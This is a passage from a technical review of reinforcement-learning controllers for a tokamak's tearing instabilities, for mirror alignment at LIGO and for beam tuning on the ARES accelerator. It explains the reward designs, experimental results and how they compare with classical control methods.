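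Physics also limits how well the onset of tearing can be predicted. In one test discharge the tearability was close to 1 from about 2.5 s, but the plasma did not tear until 3.8 s. Seo and colleagues explain that a plasma that is ready to tear may not do so, because the tearing mode also needs a seed, such as a small magnetic disturbance from another instability. They describe the moment of onset as nearly random once the tearability is high.

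### Five profiles in, two commands out

The policy observes the same five profiles as the predictor: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure. The designers chose them because the onset of tearing depends strongly on how they vary across the plasma. Each profile has 33 points, so the policy receives 165 numbers. For the safety factor it receives $1/q$, because $q$ can go to infinity at the edge of a diverted plasma. The TCV and DIII-D shape policies worked from raw magnetic signals, but this one depends on reconstruction programs that turn signals from several diagnostics into profiles in real time.

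The policy commands only the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast atoms, and the triangularity of the top of the plasma. The designers fixed the plasma current, elongation and beam torque because these strongly affect the edge safety factor and the plasma's rotation. They wanted to stay close to ITER's planned operating conditions, with an edge safety factor near 3 and a torque of at most 1 newton-metre, where disruptive tearing is a particular problem. They also fixed the bottom triangularity, which determines where the exhaust lands on the inner wall.

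Seo and colleagues limited both commands to ranges consistent with those experiments, but they do not state the ranges in the text, or any limit on how fast the commands may change. The reward does not penalise abrupt changes. The policy's changes in triangularity were large compared with typical adjustments, so the team calculated whether ITER's coils could produce the equivalent shapes and found that they could.

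DIII-D's existing control system carries out the commands by calculating the coil currents for the requested shape and dividing the requested power among eight beams. It also holds the edge safety factor and torque at the values the physicists chose. Here, conventional controllers handle all the shape control that the Next Step Fusion policies had to learn on DIII-D.

### Three thresholds on the machine

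The team ran the policies in a sequence of discharges, alongside reference discharges in which a conventional controller held $\beta_N$ at a fixed value.

| Discharge | Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, $k = 0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
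| 193280 | Policy, $k = 0.5$ | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | Policy, $k = 0.7$ | Stable to the planned end |

With $k = 0.7$, the policy raised the pressure more aggressively before 3.5 s, after which the tearability stayed around 0.7. With $k = 0.5$, it kept the tearability just below 0.5 and raised the pressure again towards the end. The $k = 0.5$ discharge had a higher time-integrated pressure than the stable reference.

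The most cautious policy failed after keeping the tearability below 0.2 until 5 s, mostly by reducing beam power. When the tearability rose, the policy called for still less power, but the beams were already at their minimum. Operators had set this minimum separately to keep the plasma from falling back into a state of poor confinement, and the designers had not included it in training. If they had, the policy might have learned to change the triangularity instead.

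Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold, but the three discharges are weak evidence for this because the onset of tearing is partly random and each threshold was tested in only one discharge. They reply to such objections that the plasma and the commands change throughout a discharge, so each one contains many control cycles. This is a reasonable point about whether the policy responds sensibly, but all the cycles in a discharge share one plasma and can end in only one disruption.

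In another DIII-D discharge, with 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating, control of the plasma current failed for reasons unrelated to the policy. The tearability jumped above the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low.

The team also compared the result with the 2020 experiment, in which Fu and colleagues switched beam power by a simple rule whenever tearability rose. The new discharge scored much higher on a common measure of fusion gain, which is proportional to $\beta_N/q^2$, with $q$ taken near the edge. Lowering $q$ from 4 to 3 raises this measure by 78% at the same pressure, and the physicists chose the lower $q$. The policy contributed by keeping the plasma stable at that $q$ and with less torque, both of which make tearing more likely.

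Seo and colleagues argue that a simple rule would work poorly because more beam power sometimes lowers the tearability, but they did not compare the policy with a simple rule that used the new predictor. Before the RL work, the group had tried cutting the beams from 7 MW to 3 MW when the predicted tearability rose. The plasma lasted more than a second longer, then tore.

### How the KSTAR rewards were set

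Seo had previously used RL to plan discharges on KSTAR, South Korea's superconducting tokamak. The simulator in *Feedforward Beta Control in the KSTAR Tokamak by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was also a neural network, trained on five years of past discharges. The policy planned the settings in advance and did not correct them from measurements during the discharge.

The KSTAR rewards measured distance from a target that a person chose. For a version with three targets, Seo, Na and colleagues, in *Simultaneous control of multiple 0D parameters by using deep reinforcement learning*, used

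$$R = -\,\mathrm{rms}\left[\frac{y - y_{\text{target}}}{\epsilon_y}\right],$$

where rms is the root mean square over three quantities: $\beta_N$, the edge safety factor, and the internal inductance, which indicates how far the current concentrates in the centre. The tolerances $\epsilon_y$ are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.04. An error of 0.1 in $\beta_N$ therefore costs as much as 0.4 in the safety factor. This is Bryson's rule from linear-quadratic control in another form, with each error divided by a hand-set acceptable deviation.

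The policy chose nine settings, including the plasma current, three beam powers and the shape. It received its reward only after the simulated plasma had evolved for one second under the new settings and relaxed for another. The targets changed at random between episodes. The team's 2022 journal paper, *Development of an operation trajectory design algorithm*, replaced $\beta_N$ with a related pressure measure and had the policy set only the plasma current and shape.

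Seo's *Machine-Learning-based 0D Parameter Control on KSTAR* reports controlling $\beta_N$ on the real machine by changing only the plasma's shape and, separately, reaching a $\beta_N$ of about 3. The doctoral thesis on the project, *강화학습을 이용한 KSTAR 토카막 운전 궤적 설계* (2022), presents the method as a replacement for the simulations and trial and error that each new target used to require. One chapter covers building the simulator, including measures against overfitting and against errors that accumulate as the network predicts one step after another. The one-step training on DIII-D avoids that accumulation.

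A target pressure is a poor objective when the plasma may tear before reaching it. *Plasma Control RL*, a set of slides by another researcher, lists as a limit of the 2021 KSTAR policy that it could not avoid such instabilities. In the DIII-D reward, the designers replaced the target pressure with a limit on predicted instability, so they had to choose $k$ instead of a pressure.

### Thresholds without a reward

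Co-author Ricardo Shousha told Nuclear Engineering International, in *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*, that one could imagine a single large reward function covering several instabilities. The group's next controller, which Rothstein, Seo and colleagues describe in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, instead uses a tearing predictor directly, with no policy or reward. When the predicted probability passes a microwave source's preset threshold, that source switches from its normal use to driving current at the $q = 2$ surface, and it switches back when the probability falls. Each source has its own threshold.

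Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that in three of the experiment's eleven discharges, the re-aimed microwaves prevented tearing under conditions that had previously led to it. The predictor was right in nine of the eleven (82%). The two failures came at lower plasma current, where a different kind of mode set off the tearing. The designers had withheld magnetic fluctuation signals from the predictor because they had used those signals to label the data and did not want it to rely on them. They suggest that including the signals might have helped.

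*TorbeamNN* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates where the microwaves land on KSTAR. The network is part of an ordinary feedback loop whose proportional and integral gains the researchers tuned by hand. In October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues still cited only the 2024 DIII-D policy as an example of RL for avoiding instabilities before they start.

### Errors in the learned model

A policy trained against a neural network can learn to exploit the network's mistakes, for example by finding a shape whose tearability the network underestimates. Seo and colleagues report no such case. Their design limited the opportunity for it, because the policy had only two bounded commands and trained on profiles from real plasmas. They also checked that the controlled discharges lay within the range of the predictor's training data.

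A test on 1,000 plasmas from the database could not have revealed the problem, because the predictor that supplied the reward also supplied the results. The policy reduced the predicted tearability in 98.6% of unstable cases and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of stable ones, which shows that it learned to increase the reward. The predictor's estimates are also sensitive to measurement errors. A 10% error in electron density shifts the predicted tearability by about 20% on average, enough to move a plasma from just under the threshold to well over it.

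The predictor also learned from discharges in which operators chose the heating and shape together, often for reasons related to the plasma's state. Its predictions may therefore be wrong when a policy changes only one of them. The independent check is whether the real plasma tore, and the published comparison of thresholds includes three such checks.

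## A gravitational-wave observatory with rewards written in the frequency domain

Physicists at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) could already write down what they wanted from a controller, whereas Seo and colleagues needed a trained network to define what their policy should avoid. The physicists wanted strong correction of slow movements and almost no action at the higher frequencies where they look for signals, so they had to state their requirements frequency by frequency. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) turned those requirements into a reward and trained a policy on it in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*. The team comes from Google DeepMind, Caltech and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, and includes both TCV papers' lead authors.

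### Keeping the mirrors aligned

LIGO's site in Livingston, Louisiana, sends laser light between suspended mirrors along two 4 km arms. Even the loudest gravitational waves change the distance between the mirrors by only about $10^{-19}$ m, while tides and ground vibration are some 13 orders of magnitude larger. Each 40 kg mirror hangs at the bottom of a chain of four pendulums, which filters out most ground motion above 10 Hz. Below about 3 Hz the pendulums don't filter out enough motion, so a feedback loop keeps the mirrors aligned by twisting them with electromagnets one stage up the chain.

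The laser light makes this harder. Several hundred kilowatts circulate in each arm, and a beam that lands off-centre turns the mirror. This couples the arm's two mirrors. In one of their joint movements, the hard mode, the light acts as a spring that raises the natural frequency from 0.57 Hz to about 1.9 Hz, by the team's calculation, and the movement becomes unstable. The policy controls the part of this mode's up-and-down tilt that is common to both arms. Buchli and colleagues describe this loop, common-hard-pitch, as the most difficult of the alignment loops.

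The optical sensors measure the tilt well below a few hertz. Between 10 and 30 Hz, their noise is orders of magnitude larger than the tilt, and the controller turns that noise into torque on the mirrors. Astronomers want to use that band to find heavier black holes and to get earlier warning of colliding neutron stars. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist on the project, told GeekWire in September 2025 that the problem resembles holding a mirror still with bare hands, which shake if they grip too tightly.

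### Loop shaping and its trade-off

In loop shaping, the engineer decides how strongly the feedback should act at each frequency $f$. Let $P(f)$ be the plant's response, $C(f)$ the controller's, and $L = PC$ the loop gain. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the mirror by $1/|1+L|$ and the sensor noise that reaches the actuator by $|C/(1+L)|$. The engineer therefore wants a large $L$ below 3 Hz, to suppress ground motion, and a very small $C$ from 10 Hz upwards, to keep sensor noise out of the actuator.

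The difficulty is the short distance between the two. In *Deep Loop Shaping*, a set of slides from November 2025, co-author Andric (2025), in *Deep Loop Shaping*, puts the required drop in mirror motion at five orders of magnitude within half a decade of frequency, roughly from 3 to 10 Hz. Every filter that steepens the drop also delays the signal, and a correction that arrives too late pushes the mirror the wrong way. Bode's integral expresses a more general limit. For a linear loop whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

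$$\int_0^\infty \ln\left|\frac{1}{1+L}\right| d\omega = \pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k),$$

where $\omega = 2\pi f$ and the $p_k$ are the loop's unstable poles, the numbers that describe how fast its unstable movements grow. The right-hand side is never negative. If the loop suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

LIGO's engineers design controllers within this limit by hand. In the usual procedure, described in Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*, they measure the plant, place perhaps 10 to 15 poles and zeros (the frequencies at which the controller's response bends), add narrow filters for the suspension's resonances, then test the result and adjust it. Designing one loop takes weeks to months. After more than a decade of such improvements, the common-hard-pitch controller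 still injected too much noise between 10 and 30 Hz. Its phase margin, which measures how much extra delay a loop can tolerate, was only 15 to 20 degrees, while Caltech's page gives more than 30 as typical.

### Where the targets came from

Buchli and colleagues derived the targets from the physics of the instrument. If the beam lands a distance $y$ from a mirror's axis and the mirror tilts by $\theta$, the length of the arm changes by $y\theta$. The beam moves on the mirror because the mirrors tilt, so $y$ is itself about $\theta$ times half the arm's length $L_a$. The team splits the tilt into a fixed offset of about 250 nanoradians (nrad) from errors in other sensors, a slow remainder from ground motion, and a tiny fast part in the signal band. After multiplying out, the part of the length change that matters is

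$$\Delta L = L_a\,(\theta_{\text{offset}} + \theta_{\text{slow}})\,\theta_{\text{fast}}.$$

Slow misalignment therefore amplifies fast noise. But once the slow tilt is well below 250 nrad, the fixed offset dominates and better alignment helps little. The team therefore set a limit of 250 nrad on the root-mean-square (RMS) alignment error.

For the fast part, this formula requires a tilt below about $10^{-17}$ rad to keep the length change below $10^{-20}$ m. Buchli and colleagues give $10^{-16}$, but replaced it with a stricter limit based on quantum back-action. Photons strike a mirror at irregular intervals, so the light's pressure fluctuates and shakes the mirror, whatever the controller does. The team calculated this effect for a 40 kg mirror and 1 MW of laser power, and required the control noise to stay ten times below it. Independent noises add as squares, so at that level the controller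 would add only about 0.5% to the back-action noise. Meeting this target meant cutting the existing controller's noise at least tenfold.

### A simulator built from measurements

The team trained its policies on a linear, single-input, single-output model of the plant, which engineers identified on the real interferometer. The hard mode is unstable, so they had to measure it with the existing controller running, by adding random signals to the actuators and recording the response. Weak signals need long measurements to stand out from the ambient noise, while strong ones can knock the laser out of resonance, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. The plant also drifts for hours as the laser heats the mirrors and changes their curvature, and every measurement takes time away from astronomy. According to Andric, this identification step, rather than the training, limited how quickly the team could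 move to a new loop.

Several simplifications in the model are expert judgements. The team treats all noise below a cut-off frequency as ground motion and all noise above it as sensor noise. It ignores a delay of about 1 ms in the control system and leaves out the upper pendulum stages, which take over most of the slow control. As a result, the simulation is unreliable below about 0.1 Hz.

Each training episode lasts 1,024 seconds of simulated time but ends early if the error passes a critical level. At the start, the simulator picks a random frequency for the unstable mode within 20% of its measured value and multiplies the ground motion by a random factor between 1 and 5. The frequency and the factor stay fixed until the episode ends.

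The policy chooses an action 256 times a second, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the planning horizon is about 4 seconds. With the TCV controller's discount factor of 0.99, the horizon would have been about 0.4 seconds, less than one swing of the hard mode.

### Filters, sigmoids and a product

The policy acts at every time step and needs a reward at each one, but a noise spectrum describes a whole stretch of signal. The team used digital filters to get frequency information at each step. If a filter passes only 8 to 20 Hz, the size of its output at any moment reflects how much of that band the signal has recently contained. Caltech's page instead describes an agent that edits a classical controller's poles and zeros, which does not match the published paper.

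The team used four filters for its best policy. The units are "counts", the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system, and one count of tilt is about 2.5 nrad.

| Component | Signal | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Tilt error | Below 3 Hz | Above 8 Hz | 20 | 300 |
| Signal band, lower part | Control action | 8–20 Hz | Below 5 Hz, above 35 Hz | 0.1 | 2.5 |
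| Signal band, upper part | Control action | 20–30 Hz | Below 5 Hz, above 45 Hz | 0.01 | 1 |
| High frequencies | Control action | 30–130 Hz | Below 15 Hz, above 150 Hz | 0.5 | 100 |

Buchli and colleagues start the highest band at 40 Hz in their main text but at 30 Hz in their supplement's settings.

Each choice in the table reflects knowledge of the instrument. The team scored the control action in the signal band rather than the mirror motion, because the motion there lies below the sensors' noise. The suspension's mechanics ensure that control action in this band produces the unwanted motion. The team split the band in two because the control action naturally falls steeply with frequency, so the upper part needs lower thresholds.

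The filters also have to be very sharp. Control action below 3 Hz is so much larger than in the signal band that even a little leakage would dominate the score, and the team found that the filters must weaken this low-frequency action by at least 120 decibels, a factor of a million. The supplement doesn't list the filter orders (in effect, the number of stages) because a standard software routine derived them from the specifications. For the alignment filter, which must weaken signals at 8 Hz by 100 decibels, the order comes out at about 12.

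Much as on TCV, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) with hand-set good and bad values then converts the size $v$ of each filter's output into a score:

$$c(v) = \frac{1}{1 + 19^{z}}, \qquad z = \frac{2v - g - b}{b - g},$$

where the good value $g$ scores 0.95 and the bad value $b$ scores 0.05. For alignment, the team scales both values with the episode's ground motion, so a policy does not lose reward merely because the simulated ground is noisy.

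The bad value mostly determines what counts as quiet, and the good value has less effect. In the upper part of the signal band, an action of 1 count scores 0.05, one of 0.5 counts scores about 0.5, and one of 0.1 counts scores 0.92. Reducing the action by another factor of ten raises the score only to 0.95.

The reward is the product of the four scores. The scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 that illustrated TCV's smooth maximum multiply to 0.16, so one low score is enough to make the reward low. Buchli and colleagues compare this to a soft logical "and". Raising the poor score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the product by half, to 0.24. Raising one of the good scores to 1.0 increases it by a ninth, to 0.18, whereas the smooth maximum with an $\alpha$ of −5 slightly penalised that improvement.

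Multiplying the scores leaves no weights to set, since a 10% improvement in any score raises the reward by 10%. The designer instead sets priorities through the good and bad values. The bad values here are 15 to 200 times the good ones, which probably helps early in training. With narrow ranges, a score near zero on one component would hide progress on all the others, as the strict reward did for the snowflake plasma on TCV.

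Buchli and colleagues added the high-frequency component as a correction. They found that policies trained without it performed very well in the other bands but sometimes put extra action into frequencies above them, where no component penalised it. A control engineer familiar with the waterbed effect would expect something like this. The team gave the component loose thresholds to discourage the extra action without constraining the policy much.

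### Inputs, limits and two deployed policies

The policy observes a history of recent tilt errors and its own previous commands. The team determined by experiment how long this history needed to be. It is 10 to 100 times longer than is usual in robotics, which Buchli and colleagues attribute to the signal processing the policy must do. The network's output passes through a function that levels off smoothly at 2,700 counts, and the simulator clips commands at 3,000 counts.

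Two policies ran on the Livingston interferometer. The reward for the earlier one used the unfiltered tilt error.

| | "Spongebob" | "Squidward" |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 26 April, 8 August | 5 December |
| Alignment error in the reward | Unfiltered | Below 3 Hz only |
| Good and bad alignment values (counts) | 2 and 30 | 20 and 300 |
| History | 128 steps (0.5 s) | 256 steps (1 s) |
| Network | Six plain layers | Convolutions, then three plain layers |

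Before deployment, the team chose a policy that earned a high reward in simulation and tested its robustness to ground motion up to ten times the nominal level, sudden pushes, brief oscillations modelled on glitches at the real observatory, and extra delays of up to 50 control steps. Engineers also inspected the spectra by eye. Buchli and colleagues explain that they needed these checks because RL does not offer the mathematical guarantees of robustness that classical design can.

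The team had also tested the method earlier on a smaller system at Caltech, a ring of three mirrors in a 40 m prototype interferometer. The reward there scored alignment error in the mirrors' coordinates and control noise in the sensors' coordinates. It combined the channels within each score using a smooth maximum, then multiplied the two scores. The policy improved alignment in every channel of the mirrors' coordinates, but not in every channel of the sensors' coordinates, where the reward scored only control noise. According to Andric, controllers in this work kept running when the team switched sensors off and on or banged on the vacuum chamber.

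### Results at Livingston

The team compared each policy with the existing linear controller, using data from just before the policy took over. All values are RMS counts.

| | "Spongebob", August 2024 | "Squidward", December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data under the policy | 3,300 s | 750 s |
| Control action at 10–30 Hz: linear controller | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Control action at 10–30 Hz: policy | 0.16 | 0.025 |
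| Reduction | 4 times | 32 times |
| Tilt error: linear controller | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Tilt error: policy | 33.5 | 33 |

The published claim that noise fell by more than 30 times, and by up to 100 times in narrower bands, is based on the December run, in which noise stayed below the target the team had derived from quantum back-action. The longer tests, which total well over an hour, used the earlier policy, which reduced noise about fourfold by the same measure. GeekWire merged the two results when it reported that the 30- to 100-fold figure was based on an hour of data.

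The two policies differ in reward, history and network, so it's unclear from the runs which change produced the sixfold improvement between them. The reward may have contributed, because the raw tilt signal above about 8 Hz is mostly sensor noise that no controller can remove. Filtering it out gives the policy a cleaner measure of what it can influence.

Both policies aligned the mirrors less well than the linear controller did. The error roughly tripled, from about 28 to 83 nrad, but stayed well inside the limit of 250 nrad. The reward encourages trading alignment for less noise. In an episode with the lowest level of ground motion, squidward's reward is 0.96 for a steady error of 11.3 counts and 0.94 for one of 33 counts, so tripling the error lowers the reward by only about 2%. The existing controller kept the mirrors nine times steadier than the specification requires, and the policy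 gave up part of that margin to reduce noise. In the slides, Andric also marks an excess of slow motion in the December run and attributes it to poor identification of the plant at low frequencies.

The control signal was also less steady over time. Searches for gravitational waves compare the data with predicted waveforms, which works best when the background noise is steady. Buchli and colleagues analysed an hour of operation under one policy, apparently spongebob, and found that it noticeably increased the variability of the control signal above about 5 Hz. They call these bursts of variability weak and judge that the overall reduction in noise outweighs them. They add that the bursts might start to matter if the detector became sensitive enough to approach its quantum limit, but they cannot yet estimate how much.

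No test has shown the observatory detecting more events. Buchli and colleagues plot how far LIGO could reach if all technical noise were removed, not just the noise from this loop. In *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, on DeepMind's website, Tracey and Buchli (2025) say that extending the method to every mirror loop could lead to hundreds more detections a year. For future work, Andric lists treating the other three hard-mode loops and demonstrating better sensitivity.

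### The linear controllers built for comparison

The 32-fold improvement over the existing controller is partly due to LIGO's cautious choice of that controller. Buchli and colleagues say the observatory deliberately runs its loops in a safe, sub-optimal configuration to avoid losing control during an observing run. A fairer test of what RL adds would compare it with the best linear controller that an algorithm could find for the same job.

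The team computed such controllers by convex optimisation, a class of problems in which a solver can be sure of finding the best answer. Each controller was a weighted sum of recent inputs. The solver minimised whichever was worse, after weighting, of the tilt error and the control action in the signal band, under four constraints:

- The total control action had to stay within 3,000 counts.
- The loop needed a set margin against changes in gain and delay.
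- The loop gain had to be below 0.1 at 8 Hz and fall steeply from there.
- The loop had to stay stable if the unstable mode's frequency moved by up to 20%, the same range the policies met in training.

In simulation, these linear controllers performed about as well as the RL policies. The Squidward policy beat the linear controllers that used the same length of history, 256 steps, even though each linear controller ran alongside a second controller that stabilised the plant and Squidward ran without one.

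Buchli and colleagues nevertheless judged the optimised linear controllers unfit for the real observatory. First, the controllers are unstable on their own, so their output grows if the feedback path breaks, for example when an actuator reaches its limit. Second, they react violently to disturbances. In a simulated glitch close to the frequency of the unstable mode, the linear controller responded with very large commands, while squidward reacted mildly. According to Andric, the policy took longer to settle and left a slow oscillation, which the team accepts as long as the mirror stays within bounds. His slides also cite the linear controllers' lack of robustness to variations in the plant as a reason not to deploy them. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth constraint, unless he meant variations other than the one it covers.

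The mild reaction is partly the result of a human design choice, since the team credits it to a hand-picked function that levels off the policy's commands. The team did not report a linear design that had to be stable on its own, and it never ran the optimised controllers on the interferometer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the policy is safer than these particular linear controllers, but weaker evidence that no linear controller could do the job.

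### A classical specification in another form?

This reward is arguably a classical specification in different notation. In H-infinity control, a method from the 1980s, the designer also assigns a weight to each frequency band, and an algorithm finds the linear controller that keeps the worst weighted response small. Buchli and colleagues describe their scheme as similar to established ways of shaping a loop's response. Any method would have needed the 250 nrad figure, the 10–30 Hz band and the back-action curve, and LIGO's physicists had to supply them. The reward is also no shorter than the controller it replaces. Its four components contain 23 hand-set numbers, counting the good and bad values and the filters' main settings, while a typical hand-made controller has 10 to 15 poles and zeros.

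Those numbers are easier to choose, though. A pole has to suit the plant's resonances, and moving it can destabilise the loop. The 30 Hz edge of a filter comes from the astronomy and doesn't change when the plant drifts, so engineers could in principle identify the plant again and retrain with the same reward. Classical optimisation also usually limits designers to linear controllers and to objectives that a solver can handle, which excludes a product of sigmoids and a controller that levels off its own commands.

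The reward also omits a delay margin and a slope for the loop gain, classical requirements that the convex design needed as explicit constraints. The policy had to learn robustness from the randomised simulator instead, and the team then checked that robustness with hand-designed tests.

An ordinary solver, given nearly the same requirements, produced linear controllers with predicted noise levels similar to the RL controller's. Much of the improvement over the existing controller therefore probably comes from writing the trade-off down explicitly and optimising it, by whatever method. RL added a controller that the team was willing to run on the real instrument.

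### After the 2024 tests

The *Science* paper appeared on 4 September 2025. On 24 October, Buchli and colleagues published a correction that restored a missing reference, changed the date of the experiment and removed a duplicated affiliation. These changes do not affect the results. An earlier version of the supplement dated the main run to 12 December 2024 in one place. The GPS time recorded with the data corresponds to 5 December, the date the paper now gives.

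Adhikari told GeekWire at the time of publication that the team would soon start discussing runs of days or weeks in Louisiana, at LIGO's other site in Washington state and eventually in India. Two months later, Andric said the tests so far had mostly been short, about 15 minutes each, and that daily operation was still unproven. He expected that a first demonstration at Virgo, the European detector in Italy, would take a few experts a few months, and that use in all the important loops might take years. The abstract of Buchli's 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, repeats the 2024 results and mentions no newer run.

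## Tuning particle accelerators: design choices tested one by one

At LIGO, the policy replaced an automatic controller, but in many accelerator control rooms people still adjust magnets by hand until the beam has the position and size an experiment needs. This tuning takes more than 2,000 hours a year at some facilities, according to Kaiser's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control* (2025). Kaiser and others at DESY, a research centre in Hamburg, trained a policy to do one such task on ARES, a small accelerator, and presented it in *Learning-based Optimisation of Particle Accelerators Under Partial Observability Without Real-World Training* (2022). *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the same policy with the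 method that accelerator physicists more often use.

### Five magnets and a screen

ARES accelerates bunches of electrons to at most 154 million electronvolts. Shortly before the experimental chamber, the beam passes through three quadrupole magnets, each of which focuses it in one direction and spreads it in the other, and two steering magnets. It then hits a screen, and a camera records the spot. Software fits a Gaussian curve to the image to measure the beam's horizontal and vertical position and its size in each direction. The operator requests values for these four quantities, and the task is to find the five magnet settings that produce them.

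The same settings give different beams on different days. Nobody can measure the beam that enters this section or how far each quadrupole is out of position, and an off-centre quadrupole steers the beam as well as focusing it. In slides on the work, Kaiser, Stein and Eichler (2022) count 9 observable quantities and at least 26 that determine the outcome.

Each try takes 10 to 20 seconds because the power supplies must reach their new settings and the camera must photograph the screen with and without the beam. Almost nothing changes between tries, so the task is more like a search than like holding a plasma in place. Kaiser and colleagues therefore call their policy an optimiser.

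### A reward for halving the error

The reward starts from an objective $O$, the logarithm of the average error in the four beam parameters:

$$O(u) = \ln\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,|b_i - b'_i|\right),$$

where $u$ stands for the magnet settings, $b$ for the measured beam, $b'$ for the requested one and $w_i$ for hand-set weights. The reward for a step is the improvement in $O$, and it counts double when the beam gets worse:

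$$r = \begin{cases} \Delta O & \text{if } \Delta O > 0 \\ 2\,\Delta O & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta O = O(u_t) - O(u_{t+1}).$$

With all weights equal to 1, some example steps earn the following:

| Average error before and after | Improvement (µm) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 µm to 500 µm | 500 | 0.69 |
| 40 µm to 20 µm | 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 µm to 200 µm | −100 | −1.39 |

Kaiser explains that with an ordinary absolute or squared error, the reward for each further improvement shrinks as the beam approaches its target. Policies trained that way tuned quickly but stopped before reaching the accuracy the screen can measure. Taking the logarithm of the error makes each halving earn the same reward, however small the error already is.

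The doubling discourages detours. Without it, and ignoring discounting, losses and gains along the way would cancel out, as in Xing and colleagues' reward on EXL-50U, so a policy could send the beam somewhere dangerous and then recover all the lost reward. With the doubling, every worsening lowers the total, so going from 100 µm to 200 µm and back lowers it by 0.69. Kaiser preferred this to explicit constraints, which someone would have to rewrite for each task. He adds that it sped up training but gives no figure.

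The logarithm also rewards accuracy that the real screen cannot measure. In simulation, reducing the error from 20 µm to 4 µm gives the same reward as reducing it from 1 mm to 0.2 mm, but the screen at ARES resolves only about 20 µm.

### Changes to the settings, and a randomised machine

The policy's action is a change to each magnet's setting. Choosing the setting itself would be simpler in a simulation, but on the real machine the calibration is never exact, and a magnet's iron core retains some magnetisation from earlier settings, an effect called hysteresis. A policy that commands changes can use measurements of the resulting beam to correct it, as human operators do. Kaiser reports that, in experiments, this choice allowed a successful transfer to ARES.

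The designers limited each change to a tenth of the magnet's range and also chose the ranges by hand. They gave the vertical steering magnet half the range of the horizontal one because it is about twice as far from the screen, so the same angle moves the beam about twice as far.

The policy observes 13 numbers: the four measured beam parameters, the four requested ones and the five current magnet settings. On a poster, Kaiser, Stein and Eichler describe the magnet settings as a very short history that helps the policy cope with what it cannot observe. Every episode starts with the quadrupoles at +10, −10 and +10 m⁻² and the steering magnets at zero. This focus-defocus-focus pattern comes from accelerator theory and speeds up learning. Kaiser and colleagues found that the policy does slightly worse on large beams, and they suspect the cause is the starting pattern, which operators mostly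 use to make small beams.

At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws the unknown quantities and the target at random:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy of the incoming beam | 80 to 160 MeV |
| Position of the incoming beam | ±1 mm |
| Size of the incoming beam | 10 to 500 µm |
| Misalignment of quadrupoles and screen | ±0.5 mm |
| Requested position | ±2 mm |
| Requested size | 0 to 2 mm |

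Kaiser derived the ranges from knowledge of the machine and the screen's dimensions. Randomising the incoming beam and misalignments serves the same purpose as the hidden plasma parameters did on TCV.

Kaiser and colleagues compare the alternatives in words, not scores, so their design choices can't be ranked by importance the way Park and colleagues ranked their inputs for simulated robots. The clearest evidence that the choices mattered as a whole is that many earlier policies did well in simulation but sometimes failed altogether on ARES. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the eventual success to these choices together with time-consuming fine-tuning.

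Kaiser and his collaborators wrote their own simulator, Cheetah, to speed up training. Training took six million steps, which Kaiser estimates would need about three years of continuous beam time on ARES, or about 14 days with an existing simulator, Ocelot. Cheetah is less detailed than Ocelot but cut training to 14 hours and, with a revised setup, to under an hour. Almost 500 automatic tests check Cheetah, some by comparing it with established codes.

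### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation needs no training beforehand. The algorithm tries a few settings, then fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the result of any other setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It chooses the next setting with a formula called the acquisition function, which balances trying settings predicted to do well against trying settings whose results are uncertain. It then adds the new result to the model and repeats.

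Bayesian optimization also requires design choices. For ARES, Kaiser and colleagues used the same logarithmic error as in the RL reward, plus 10 if the beam is on the screen and minus 10 if it is not. They also chose the family of statistical models, the acquisition function, five random tries at the start and the same limit on each change as for RL. They kept each quadrupole to one polarity to avoid slow reversals of the power supplies. But changes to any of these choices take effect at the next run, whereas changing the RL reward requires retraining.

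They compared the two methods first in simulation, on 300 random combinations of target, incoming beam and misalignments. They also tested three simpler methods, only in simulation: random search; Nelder–Mead, which moves a small group of candidate settings towards better results; and extremum seeking, which wiggles all the settings and shifts them in the direction that improves the result. A trial succeeded if the average error fell below 40 µm.

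| Conditions | Method | Median final error (µm) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Random search | 460 | 0% |
| Simulation | Nelder–Mead | 270 | 1% |
| Simulation | Extremum seeking | 81 | 17% |
| Simulation | Bayesian optimisation | 45 | 43% |
| Simulation | RL policy | 4 | 92% |
| Simulation, realistic screen, beam centred first | Bayesian optimisation | 23 | 85% |
| Simulation, realistic screen, beam centred first | RL policy | 4 | 95% |
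| ARES, beam centred first | Bayesian optimisation | 44 | 45% |
| ARES, beam centred first | RL policy | 24 | 55% |

### Twenty-two trials on ARES

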